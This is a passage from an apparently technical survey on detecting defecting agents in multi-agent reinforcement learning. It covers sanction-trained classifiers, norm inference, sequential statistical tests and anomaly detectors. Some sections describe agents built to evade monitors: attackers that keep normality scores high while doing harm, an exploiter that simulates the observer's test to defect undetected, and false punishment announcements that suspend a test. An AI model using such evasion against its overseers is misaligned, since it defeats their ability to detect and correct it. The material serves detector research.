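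A designer can check whether the frozen network still covers the situations the agents are in by training a second network on late episodes and comparing the two networks' outputs on the same observations. To measure how much disagreement to expect by chance, the designer can train two networks on the same data from different random starting points. If the frozen network and the second network disagree more than that, the frozen one probably no longer covers those situations.

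## Taking labels from other agents' sanctions

A designer who has no written rule to check and no policies of known cooperativeness may still have one source of labels in the agents' own sanctions. Companies whose agents share an environment often keep rewards and policies private, but sanctions can be public. For example, other drivers hear a car horn, and anyone can read a one-star review. If agents mostly punish those who break the norm, a record of who punished whom identifies the defectors without separate labeling, and it keeps growing while the agents learn. Using these labels is difficult because the agents that produce them are also learning, partly from the detector trained on those labels.

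In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built an agent called the Classifier Norm Model around such a detector. Each agent trains its own classifier to predict whether the group would punish what it sees. In this model, an act counts as a breach only because the group has punished similar acts before.

### How a zap becomes a label

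Agents in these games can zap each other with a short-range beam. Whenever agent *i* can zap agent *j*, the game records *i*, *j*, the context *c*, and a label *z*, which is 1 if *i* zapped *j* and 0 if it didn't, so not zapping counts as approval. Every agent can read the whole record, including events it did not see.

Vinitsky and colleagues use a single image as the context, showing what *i* saw just before it acted, though the context could be everything *i* has observed so far. One image is enough because their games change an agent's colour to show what it has recently done. The apple game has no such cue, so an image of an agent walking away from a bare patch would not show who stripped it.

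With 16 agents, a 100-step segment of play can contain up to 1,600 chances to zap. From each batch, training takes a random sample of 32 that ended in a zap and 1,024 that did not, and minimises

L = −(1/32) Σ log Ψ(c) − (1/1024) Σ log(1 − Ψ(c))

where Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of a zap, the first sum runs over the zaps and the second over the rest. Without this balancing, a classifier could score well by always predicting that nobody will fire. The classifier trains on the same batches of experience as the policy, so the two change together until a preset step, when the classifier's learning rate drops to zero.

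Balancing the classes so that they carry equal weight also means that the best possible Ψ(c) exceeds 0.5 exactly when the group punishes in context *c* more often than it does on average. If agents zap at 3% of their opportunities overall, a behaviour that draws a zap only 4% of the time counts as disapproved, so a small early bias in who gets zapped is enough to create a norm.

The prediction then influences the agent's behaviour. An agent that zaps when its classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5 receives a bonus α, and one that zaps when the probability is lower receives a penalty β. An agent that doesn't zap receives neither. The policy also takes the classifier's output as an input, so it can learn to zap when that output is "punish". In the main experiments β is twice α, so this term gives a net reward for zapping only if more than two thirds of an agent's zaps agree with its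 classifier.

### Results in two games

In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by settling on one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and half from green, and replanting takes time an agent could use to eat. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow well only if the agents clear one of two kinds of pollution and leave the other. Agents take the colour of whatever they last planted or cleaned and can turn grey when they eat, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider. A zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it for another 25 steps.

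Vinitsky and colleagues compared groups that had the classifier with groups of the same learning agents without it, in 20 runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, the classifier groups planted more than half the field in one colour on average and collected more reward, even after subtracting what they lost by being zapped. In Clean Up, they concentrated on one kind of pollution and again collected more reward. The paper plots these rewards over training but gives no final figures.

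The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Clean Up, so the groups' improvement must have come from a change in who was zapped and when. In the berry game, agents were more likely to be punished for free-riding, or for planting the second most common colour, than for planting the dominant one.

### Conditions for a useful norm

A group can settle on a norm that no agent prefers, as in some runs of Allelopathic Harvest that ended with mostly blue berries. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group then enforces that norm.

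The classifier also has to stop learning. In Clean Up, groups whose classifiers kept training reached a high return early and then lost most of it. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but suggest two explanations. Agents that have just started to cooperate may still receive stray zaps, which teach the classifier to treat cooperation as punishable. Or the punished behaviour may disappear, leaving no examples in the record, so the classifier forgets how to recognise it and the behaviour returns.

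The time to freeze the classifier was chosen by training a group without freezing and noting when the classifier's balanced accuracy passed 0.9. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of zaps and the share of non-zaps that the classifier predicts correctly. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text gives the freezing time as 50 million steps and the appendix gives it as 100 million, in runs of about 500 million. So the detector learns online for at most the first fifth of training. After that, like any fixed detector, it can become less accurate as the agents keep learning. Its accuracy stayed fairly high in these games, where most of the change in planting had happened by 100 million steps.

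In Clean Up, agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with the full public record of zaps.

The visible cue also caused false alarms. In an early version of the berry game, eating turned an agent grey even when the whole field was already one colour and there was little left to plant. Agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others would not mistake them for free-riders. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore made agents turn grey less often as one colour took over. In Clean Up, they let an agent eat 20 apples before it turned grey. These changes reduced false alarms by altering what agents display, which a designer can usually do only in a simulation.

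### How early mistakes grow

Any zap counts as disapproval, whatever the reason. Agents in both games also zap to keep rivals away from food. Vinitsky and colleagues think the classifier may at first have learned something as simple as "zap an agent that might compete with you for a berry". Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to use their beam for the same purpose without any norm.

Suppose each round of the apple game brings 1,000 chances to zap someone: 100 against agents stripping a patch, 300 against compliant agents picking at a rich patch, and 600 against compliant agents elsewhere. Agents zap rivals at rich patches 6% of the time, because fewer rivals means more apples, and zap everyone else 2% of the time by accident. The average zap rate is 3.2%, so a classifier with balanced classes flags picking at a rich patch and clears stripping. Suppose the bonus then leads agents to double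 their zap rate against the flagged behaviour each round and halve it against the rest, while the classifier keeps retraining on the results.

| Round | Zap rate at rich patches | Zap rate against everyone else | Zaps at compliant agents | Zaps at strippers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 30 | 2 | 64% |
| 2 | 12% | 1% | 42 | 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 24% | 0.5% | 75 | 0.5 | 85% |
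| 4 | 48% | 0.25% | 145.5 | 0.25 | 90% |

By the fourth round, the classifier has reached the accuracy that Vinitsky and colleagues used to decide when to freeze their classifier, but mistaken punishments have grown almost fivefold and it flags no strippers. Its accuracy rose only because the agents came to act on its predictions. The norm may even do harm, since it pushes compliant agents from rich patches toward the sparse ones that the patch rule protects.

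The same loop can also produce the right norm. If agents had zapped strippers 6% of the time at the start and everyone else 2%, the classifier would have flagged stripping and the group would have learned to punish it. The outcome depends on whom the agents zap more often at the start, and the classifier's agreement with later zaps cannot show which outcome occurred. To find out, a designer needs labels from another source, such as a simulator's count of violations or a small sample that a person has judged.

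### A baseline that punished every action

Tang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme result when they compared their own punishment method with several others, including one they call CNM. In the two-player Coin Game, both CNM agents ended up punishing every action. They pursued only the bonus for punishing, and neither learned to collect coins.

It is unclear whether this baseline was the Classifier Norm Model (CNM). Tang and colleagues cite a different paper for it, *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), whose method has no classifier. Punishing can also increase an agent's reward in that method, but only because the agent keeps the fines it imposes. Tang and colleagues' description of CNM as a method that encourages punishment through added "pseudo-rewards" fits Vinitsky and colleagues' agent better. They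 give no implementation details, so the result is weak evidence against either method.

The Classifier Norm Model could plausibly fail in this way. If all the agents punish everything, the record contains no approvals, a classifier trained on it will predict punishment everywhere, and every zap will earn the bonus. With only two agents, no third agent can add examples of approval by holding back. The penalty β and the freeze should make this failure less likely, if the classifier learns to predict approval in some cases before it stops training. Tang and colleagues also tested LPOLA, another method that adds a bonus for punishing, and it did worse than plain independent learners in three of their four spatial games. They think the bonus distracted the agents from the game's own reward.

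Yaman and colleagues' method avoids self-reinforcing labels by judging a norm by how much it benefits the group. Each agent repeatedly chooses a role, such as hunter or cleaner, and a table sets how much an agent in one role must reward or fine a neighbour in another. All agents apply the table automatically. An outer loop makes a small random change to the table, lets a group learn its roles under the new version, and keeps the change if the average payoff rises by more than the penalty for any extra rules. Under one norm that evolved this way, hunters fined foragers 1.45 and rewarded cleaners with 0.60.

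With this method, a mistaken fine cannot reinforce itself unless it also raises the group's payoff. But the method assumes that all agents can see each other's roles, which is what a detector has to work out. Testing candidate norms also takes many full learning runs, and the search can fail. In two versions of a shared-pasture game, only 4 and 7 of 30 searches found a norm that kept the pasture alive.

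### Fixed rules and practice at enforcing them

The loop also breaks if something outside the group determines what counts as a violation. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies such groups and finds that arbitrary rules can help agents learn to enforce and obey norms in general. A manuscript of that work, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), describes the experiment.

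Eight agents at a time, from a population of twelve, collect berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every berry that agent collects is worth only 1 point. This delay makes the cause hard to learn from experience. In some groups, the poisonous berry is taboo, and the game marks any agent that eats it with a colour that only the others can see. An agent that is zapped loses 35 points. The agent that zapped it gains 15 if the target is marked and loses 20 if not, so zapping gains points on average only when more than 57% of zaps hit marked agents. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents face a similar threshold, but theirs depends on a classifier trained on their own zaps rather than on a mark determined only by what the target ate.

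The agents first learned to stop zapping unmarked players, then to enforce the taboo, and then to obey it. Obedience came last because agents have no reason to change their behaviour until others reliably punish violations. Groups with the taboo earned more reward than groups without it. Groups with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, earned still more, even though the direct effect of enforcing it was only to reduce reward. Köster and colleagues explain that a second rule gives agents more practice at spotting and hitting marked agents, a skill that carries over between rules. Skill at obeying does not carry over, because each forbidden berry looks different. The gain may be temporary, since an earlier version of the study, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, reported it in the middle stages of learning.

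If agents without marks also learn to punish before they learn to punish accurately, the earliest sanctions will be the least accurate labels. A detector could then do better by ignoring them or giving later sanctions more weight. An arbitrary rule against eating a harmless berry would give a detector that learns from sanctions more examples of punished behaviour. But the detector would also flag agents for eating the berry, and no one could tell from the record of sanctions alone that this rule mattered less than the other rule.

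### Inferring the norm from compliance

An observer can learn about a norm even without seeing sanctions. For example, an agent that walks past a ripe apple it could easily have taken may be following a rule. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) learn this way.

The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, some of which forbid an action ("don't take apples from another agent's territory") while others require one ("clean the river within 20 steps if it gets too dirty"). For each candidate, it plans what the other agents would do if that norm were in force, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

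P(norm | act) ∝ P(act | norm) · P(norm)

The method assumes that the learner can see the full state and everyone's actions, and that it understands the environment and the other agents well enough to plan as they would. It also assumes that all the other agents know the norms for certain and generally comply. It updates each norm separately, as though no other norm existed, because considering every combination would take far too long.

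Suppose an agent would leave the last apple in a patch 20% of the time if there were no rule against taking it, and 95% of the time if there were. Each apple left behind multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. A learner that starts out 5% confident that the rule exists is more than 95% confident after seeing four such apples. This is far faster than learning from sanctions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner picked up most of the norms that three experienced agents were following within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps.

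A norm learned this way is an explicit rule, so it can be used directly as a detector and will label the same behavior the same way even as the agents change.

However, the learner also accepts many norms that nobody follows. The table shows its average precision (the share of accepted norms that were real) and recall (the share of real norms accepted) when it accepts every norm to which it assigns a probability of at least 95%.

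| Norms in force | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

More observation raised recall but lowered precision. Some false norms came from accidents of the environment. For example, the river rarely became very dirty because agents kept cleaning it, so the learner inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. Other false norms were near-duplicates of real ones, with slightly different thresholds. A detector that used all the accepted norms would raise many false alarms, though some of the false norms cover situations that seldom occur. The learner also missed one real norm, that farmers must pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase their cleaners to pay them and often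 failed, so the learner's confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4.

Widespread defection would also cause the learner to miss a norm. In the example of the last apple, an agent takes the apple 5% of the time if the rule exists and 80% if it doesn't, so each apple taken divides the odds that the rule exists by 16. If agents take the last apple in more than about 36% of cases, the evidence against the rule outweighs the evidence for it, and the learner concludes that there is no rule. The method would therefore fail when a group most needs a detector, as in the phase when Perolat and colleagues' agents were taking everything within reach.

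The assumption that everyone else knows the norms is also false when all the agents are still learning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this case with three learners and no experienced agents. Each learner repeatedly sampled a set of norms from its current beliefs and followed them for a while. The others took this compliance as evidence that the norms were real and became more likely to follow them, which provided more evidence. The group converged on shared norms, but many of them served no purpose. Sanctions create a similar loop, but here early guesses became norms without any punishment.

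Useful norms could also disappear. In another experiment, each of six agents lived for a fixed number of steps, then was replaced by a newcomer with little belief in any norm. A ban on picking apples from sparse areas survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, because every agent followed it in view of all the others. The duty to clean the river disappeared even when they lived for 600 steps. Only two agents had this duty at a time, so a newcomer had one example to learn from. Agents also redrew their norms every ten steps and often stopped cleaning halfway, which looked to observers as if they had no duty to clean.

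## Detecting departures from expected behaviour without labels

A detector needs no examples of defection if its designer can describe how a compliant agent behaves. The detector compares each agent's behaviour with that description and flags agents that depart from it too far or too often. This can catch kinds of defection that nobody has seen before, whereas a trained classifier mostly recognises the kinds in its labelled examples. But it also flags compliant agents when the description doesn't fit their behaviour, and the behaviour of agents that are still learning is hard to predict.

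A single departure rarely proves that an agent is defecting, because even an agent that follows the patch rule sometimes takes a last apple by mistake. So besides a model of compliant behaviour, the detector needs a statistic that keeps a running total of the evidence, and a threshold that the total must cross before the detector flags an agent.

### How many observations a verdict takes

The standard way to add up such evidence is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Suppose an observer repeatedly sees the same agent arrive at a patch with one apple left. A compliant agent takes the apple on 5% of these occasions and a defector on 30%. After each occasion, the observer adds this amount to a running total S:

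log [P(what the agent did | defector) / P(what the agent did | compliant)]

With natural logarithms, taking the apple adds log(0.30/0.05) = 1.792, and leaving it adds log(0.70/0.95) = −0.305. The observer stops as soon as S reaches one of two thresholds, which depend on the false-alarm rate *f* and the miss rate *m* that the designer will accept:

- Flag the agent if S ≥ log[(1 − *m*)/*f*].
- Clear the agent if S ≤ log[*m*/(1 − *f*)].

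For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the thresholds are 4.55 and −2.99. The observer would flag an agent that took three of the first five last apples, and clear one that left all of the first ten untouched.

For a defector, S ends near 4.55 in 95% of cases and near −2.99 in the other 5%, which averages 4.18. S rises on average by 0.3 × 1.792 − 0.7 × 0.305 = 0.324 per occasion, so the test takes an average of about 4.18 / 0.324 ≈ 13 occasions. The true figure is slightly higher because the last step usually carries S past the threshold.

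| Share of last apples that defectors take | Average rise in S per occasion, for a defector | Average occasions until a verdict on a defector | Average occasions until a verdict on a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.324 | 13 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 202 | 174 |

Stopping early saves a lot of observation. An observer who fixed the number of occasions in advance would need about 400 to reach the same error rates in the 10% case. The saving is similar in the harvest example, where compliant agents average 3 apples per 100 steps and defectors average 4. The sequential test needs eight or nine 100-step stretches on average, and a fixed sample needs 16.

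The table also shows that defecting less often helps an agent avoid detection. The 10% defector has taken about 20 last apples by the time of the verdict, compared with about 4 for the 30% defector, so it does more damage in total, though more slowly.

*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) extends Wald's test to policies that depend on the state of the game. At each step, the test divides the probability of the agent's action under a suspected alternative policy by the action's probability under the policy the agent should follow. It multiplies these ratios over time and flags the agent when the product exceeds *n*/α, where *n* is the number of agents monitored. The chance of flagging any compliant agent is then at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. With 16 agents and α at 1%, the threshold is 1,600, and by the paper's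 bound, flagging the 30% defector takes at most about 28 occasions on average.

Detection time also depended on the size of the deviation. In a small soccer game, a player usually followed its prescribed policy but followed a more timid one with probability ε. Detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², so halving ε quadrupled it. The same relationship held in a predator-prey game where the monitor did not know ε and averaged the evidence over a range of candidate values.

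A second test by Gauthier and colleagues, for repeated games with no changing state, would be a poor detector of defectors. It checks whether agents are playing an equilibrium by gathering evidence against an agent whenever another action would have earned it more. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more, so this test would flag the cooperators. As before, the reference policy has to follow the norm, whether or not that policy is an equilibrium.

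### When acts come in runs or policies change

The figures of 13 and 202 assume that each occasion is independent of the one before. But an agent's acts often come in runs, because the same policy meets similar situations one after another. Suppose the observer sees five occasions on each visit an agent makes to an area, and the agent takes the apple either on all five or on none. Compliant agents still take it at a rate of 5%, and defectors at 30%. One visit on which the agent takes the apples is now enough to flag it, and two visits on which it takes none are enough to clear it. The false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), and the miss rate rises from 5% to 49% (0.70²). The simplest remedy is to count each visit as one observation, but then reaching a decision on a defector takes about 13 visits, or 65 occasions.

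The figures also depend on both rates staying fixed. With the 30% defector as the alternative, S tends to rise for any agent that takes more than about 14.6% of last apples. If compliant agents start taking 15%, perhaps because crowding leads to more mistakes, the test will flag roughly 40% of them.

An agent can also start to defect after complying for a long time, when Wald's test has already cleared it. If the observer removes the lower threshold and keeps watching, S falls by about 0.2 per occasion while the agent complies, reaching about −100 after 500 occasions. The agent could then defect for more than 300 occasions before S reached the upper threshold.

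The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log [P(x_t | defector) / P(x_t | compliant)])

Here x_t is what the agent does on occasion *t*. The observer flags the agent when S_t reaches a threshold *h*. Past good behaviour has no lasting effect on S_t, so the detection delay is about the same whether the agent starts defecting on occasion 50 or occasion 5,000.

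The drawback is that every compliant agent will eventually be flagged by chance, so the designer can only choose how rare false alarms are. With independent observations, a threshold of *h* = log(10,000) = 9.21 ensures an average of at least 10,000 occasions between false alarms for each compliant agent. At that threshold, it takes about 28 occasions to detect a switch to taking 30% of last apples, and more than 400 to detect a switch to 10%.

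CUSUM still needs to know how compliant agents and defectors behave, so drift misleads it too.

### Looking for any change in rewards

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva avoid specifying the behaviour before or after a change. Their detector watches only the total reward from each episode, in three steps. It first averages the rewards over the last eight episodes. It then tracks how much this average moves from one episode to the next:

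V_e = b(R̄_e − R̄_{e−1})² + (1 − b)V_{e−1}

where R̄_e is the average after episode *e*, V_e is the recent variability and *b* is the weight on the latest movement. Finally, it compares the ten latest values of V with a sample of earlier ones. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions, and the detector raises an alarm when this exceeds about 0.92. The gap cannot be larger than 1, so the two samples must hardly overlap.

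The results described earlier came from changing the reward function. Changing the colours of the landmarks that the agents had to find gave similar results. The table gives averages for the colour change over three runs.

| Episodes averaged | Weight *b* | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.667 | 262 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 674 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 1,100 | 8 |
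| 8 | 0.5 | 142 | 44 |
| 8 | 1 | No detection | 0 |

Small changes in the settings make a large difference, and not always in an obvious direction. Averaging over either fewer or more episodes lengthened the delay. The first row is also the main result, and its settings were compared with the others on the same three runs, so they may work less well elsewhere.

The method has more basic problems as a detector of defectors. Both agents receive the same reward, so an alarm doesn't show which agent changed, or whether the task changed instead. A designer could run a separate copy on each agent's harvest in the apple game, but an honest agent that suddenly finds a better route would trigger it as a new defector would. A defector that changes slowly might not trigger it, because the second step gives gradual changes little weight. An alarm is therefore a better reason to check whether the detector's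 model is out of date than to sanction an agent.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

Rewards are more informative when the observer knows what they should be if everyone cooperates. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) build an agent that uses only its own rewards to decide whether its partner is cooperating.

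The game Fishery was designed for this purpose. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish 3, so the pair scores highest if both let young fish pass, but each agent can score more for itself by catching them too.

The agent first trains a cooperative and a selfish policy against a copy of itself, changing the rewards much as Wang and colleagues did. During the game, it simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector. From these it sets a threshold for its own total reward at step *t*:

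T_t = (1 − α) · C_t + α · D_t

C_t is a low percentile of the agent's simulated totals with a cooperative partner, and D_t is its average total with a defecting one. In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer used the 10th percentile and set α to 0.05. The agent cooperates while its actual total is above T_t and plays selfishly while it is below. The low percentile allows for bad luck and for partners who cooperate slightly differently from the simulated one. A lower percentile or a higher α makes the agent more lenient.

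An agent using a simpler, fixed threshold provably settles into cooperation with a cooperative partner eventually. A partner that keeps the agent's long-run average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires average rewards to converge to a long-run rate that does not depend on where the game starts. The apple game doesn't meet this condition within an episode, because one early mistake can lower everyone's reward until the reset.

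In Fishery, the agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. But a method based on outcomes can only respond after the harm has occurred. An earlier method by the same researchers, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, estimates the consequences of each act in advance (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*).

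After each of the partner's actions, the agent simulates the rest of the game with that action and with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen, assuming in both cases that both players cooperate afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward measures how much the partner gained by deviating. The agent adds up these gains, and when the total crosses a threshold, it plays selfishly for long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained.

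Because the sum counts gains rather than unexpected actions, it doesn't penalise a partner that cooperates by a different but equally good route. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that stopped cooperating for good as soon as its partner took any action that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have produced. In the Coin Game, two such agents earned 2 points each, the same as two defectors. Two agents that counted gains earned 63 each, close to the 68 of two agents that always cooperated.

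Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two methods in a modified game of Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. They also ran a risky version, in which the other player loses 20 with probability 10% and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is still 2.

| Game | Method | Reward against a defector, relative to defecting back | What the partner gains by cooperating instead of defecting |
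|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Own rewards | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard | Estimated gains | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky | Own rewards | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky | Estimated gains | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The methods did about equally well in the standard game. In the risky game, the agent that relied on its own rewards lost much more to defectors, and its partner did better by defecting than by cooperating. A partner that defects can score ten points in the risky game and still have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of having cost the agent nothing. Until a loss occurs, the agent's rewards contain no evidence of the defection. These games lasted 1,000 steps, and the losses would eventually have shown in a longer game.

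Stripping a patch is similar, because the harm to others comes later. Relying on rewards also causes false alarms when rewards fall for reasons other than defection. When the stock collapsed in the runs by Perolat and colleagues, every agent's harvest fell, and each could have concluded that the others were defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that if a hidden factor scales both players' rewards equally, an agent could use the difference or ratio between the two rewards instead. This would help with shared changes, provided the agent can see its partner's reward. In a larger group, a low reward still wouldn't show which of the others was responsible.

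Estimating gains avoids some of these problems but needs more information. The observer must see the partner's actions and simulate their effects, which Peysakhovich and Lerer note may be impossible when part of the game is hidden.

### Predicting what the others will do

Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned model of behaviour that needs no simulator when it runs. Each agent has a recurrent neural network for every teammate. The network reads the agent's own observations so far and outputs a probability for each action the teammate might take next. The agent then calculates a normality score for that teammate:

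c_t = average over the last *w* steps of log [p(action taken) / p(most likely action)]

The score is 0 if the teammate always takes the most likely action, and falls when the teammate takes actions to which the network assigned a low probability. The agent flags the teammate when the score drops below a threshold. Dividing by the probability of the most likely action makes the score less sensitive to situations where actions are hard to predict. For example, if all the actions are equally likely, none of them lowers the score.

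This also means that an agent that always takes the most likely action gets a perfect score, even if compliant agents take that action only 60% of the time. A likelihood ratio like the one Gauthier and colleagues use could detect the difference, but it requires an alternative policy to compare with.

Kazari and colleagues tested the score on cooperative teams in two StarCraft scenarios, a game of tag and a foraging game, with an attacker controlling one agent. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that an episode with an attack looks more abnormal than one without. When the attacker chose the agent's actions to minimise the team's reward, AUC was between 0.979 and 1. When the attacker altered what the agent observed, AUC was between 0.873 and 0.999. In the larger StarCraft scenario, where episodes last up to 150 steps, the detector took fewer than ten steps on average to flag either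 attack, with almost no false alarms. It took longer in tag, relative to the length of an episode, because the early moves are close to random.

A short window *w* slowed detection because the score varied so much that the threshold had to be very low to prevent false alarms. A window covering the whole episode worked well, but a shorter one would be needed for an agent whose policy changes.

Selfish defectors are probably harder to detect than these attackers. An attacker that tries to make the team fail will often take actions that no compliant agent would take. A defector in the apple game still collects apples, so most of its actions are the same as a compliant agent's.

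Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to keep their scores high while harming the team. In most of the games, the attackers that were harder to detect did less harm. But in the foraging game, one such attacker did as much harm as an attacker that didn't try to hide, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. They suggest that such failures may occur because agents see too little of what their teammates see to predict them well, or because the task depends on such precise coordination that a small deviation does great harm.

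Kazari and colleagues waited until the team had finished learning, so that its policies would no longer change, and then trained the predictors for 20,000 episodes. If the team kept learning, honest agents' normality scores would gradually fall.

### Honest agents that explore or improve

The main objection to flagging departures from a model is that an honest agent can look abnormal because it is learning. Learning agents have to try actions that their current policy doesn't favour, and good learners find better policies than the one in the model.

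Exploration alone can make a compliant agent look like a defector. Suppose a compliant agent normally takes 5% of last apples, but explores by acting at random 10% of the time, and then takes half of them. Overall it takes 9.5%, almost as many as the defector that takes 10%. The test, which needed 202 occasions to confirm the defector, would flag this agent about nine times in ten.

In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché propose a method called learning tit-for-tat. It tests whether the other agent's behaviour is consistent with a cooperative learning algorithm, one that is learning to maximise the two agents' total reward, rather than with a fixed policy.

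The observer runs such an algorithm too, using the experience that both agents share. As its copy improves, it predicts more accurately how an honest partner would act. The prediction includes exploration. In the experiments, an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is its estimate of the total reward that will follow and τ is a temperature. A high temperature makes its choices nearly random. The temperature falls on a known schedule, but the observer doesn't know the starting value, so it tries several and keeps the one that best fits the partner's actions.

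The same act is therefore weaker evidence of defection early in training. Suppose honest agents, because they are exploring, take 25% of last apples at first and 5% later, while a defector takes 30% throughout. In Wald's test, taking a last apple would add only 0.18 to S in the early period and 1.79 later. This protects honest beginners from being flagged, but confirming a defector would take about 650 occasions at the early rates, compared with 13 at the later ones.

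Learning tit-for-tat uses a different test, because the observer doesn't know how a defector would behave. It trains a second, flexible model to predict the partner's actions without assuming that the partner is cooperative. At the end of each 20-step episode, it compares how well the two models predicted recent actions:

Δ = mean log-likelihood under the cooperative model − mean log-likelihood under the flexible model

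The observer recalculates Δ on many random resamples of the data (a bootstrap) and takes the *q*th quantile of the results. If this quantile, averaged over recent episodes, is below zero, the observer concludes that its partner is defecting and spends the next episode trying to minimise the partner's reward. About 95% of the resampled differences must favour the flexible model before the observer punishes when *q* is 0.95, but only about 55% when *q* is 0.55.

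Clifton and Riché tested the method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, with ten runs of each. Agents using it learned to cooperate with each other and punished a selfish learner, though doing so greatly reduced their own payoffs. The researchers also built an "exploiter" that simulates the observer's test and defects only when the simulation indicates that it will pass. The exploiter also ended up cooperating in both games.

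The exploiter still profited in the short run. The table shows average rewards per step over the first 4,000 steps of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

| Observer's *q* | Partner | Observer's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Honest, *q* = 0.95 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 0.55 | Honest, *q* = 0.55 | −1.28 | −1.20 |
| 0.95 | Exploiter expecting 0.95 | −1.41 | −0.98 |
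| 0.55 | Exploiter expecting 0.95 | −0.91 | −1.81 |

A lenient observer lost to an exploiter that knew its setting. A strict observer caught the same exploiter, but two strict honest agents did worse together than two lenient ones, probably because they sometimes punished each other by mistake. When Clifton and Riché treated the choice of setting as a game, the observer's equilibrium strategy was to use a setting of 0.95 with probability 0.88 and 0.55 with probability 0.12. Because the setting is random, an exploiter can't be sure how much it can exploit the observer without being caught.

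The test can also mistake harmless differences for defection. In the Coin Game, an agent can often reach a coin by several routes of equal length. When the temperature was low, small errors in the observer's estimates made one route look much more likely than the others, so a partner that took a different route could seem to be defecting. Clifton and Riché fixed this by treating actions with nearly equal estimated values as equally likely. This doesn't solve the larger problem that an honest agent will also fit the cooperative model badly if it uses a different learning algorithm or discovers a good strategy before the observer's copy does. For this, Clifton and Riché propose that the agents' designers agree in advance on a measure of total welfare and a class of algorithms for maximising it.

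Clifton and Riché also assume that there are only two agents, and that each sees the full state and both agents' actions and rewards. In the apple game, an observer would have to guess much of the experience its neighbours were learning from, so its copy of each neighbour would gradually diverge from the real one, even if that neighbour was honest.

An honest agent may act differently while it is being punished, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. In learning tit-for-tat, an agent announces when it is punishing, and its partner stops updating its models and doesn't punish back for the rest of the episode. This prevents one mistaken verdict from causing another, but it depends on honest announcements. A defector that could falsely announce punishment could suspend the test whenever it defected.

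## Learning from few labels that go out of date

Without labels, a detector has trouble telling a new kind of defector from an honest agent that has found a better strategy. Even a few labelled examples of current behaviour would help, but these are scarce while the agents keep learning. Defections are rare, and become rarer if sanctions work. Labels often arrive long after the behaviour they describe, and an agent that nobody inspects may never get one.

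### Rare defections

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses a dataset of card payments. About 0.2% of them are fraudulent, so a detector that cleared every payment would be right about 99.8% of the time.

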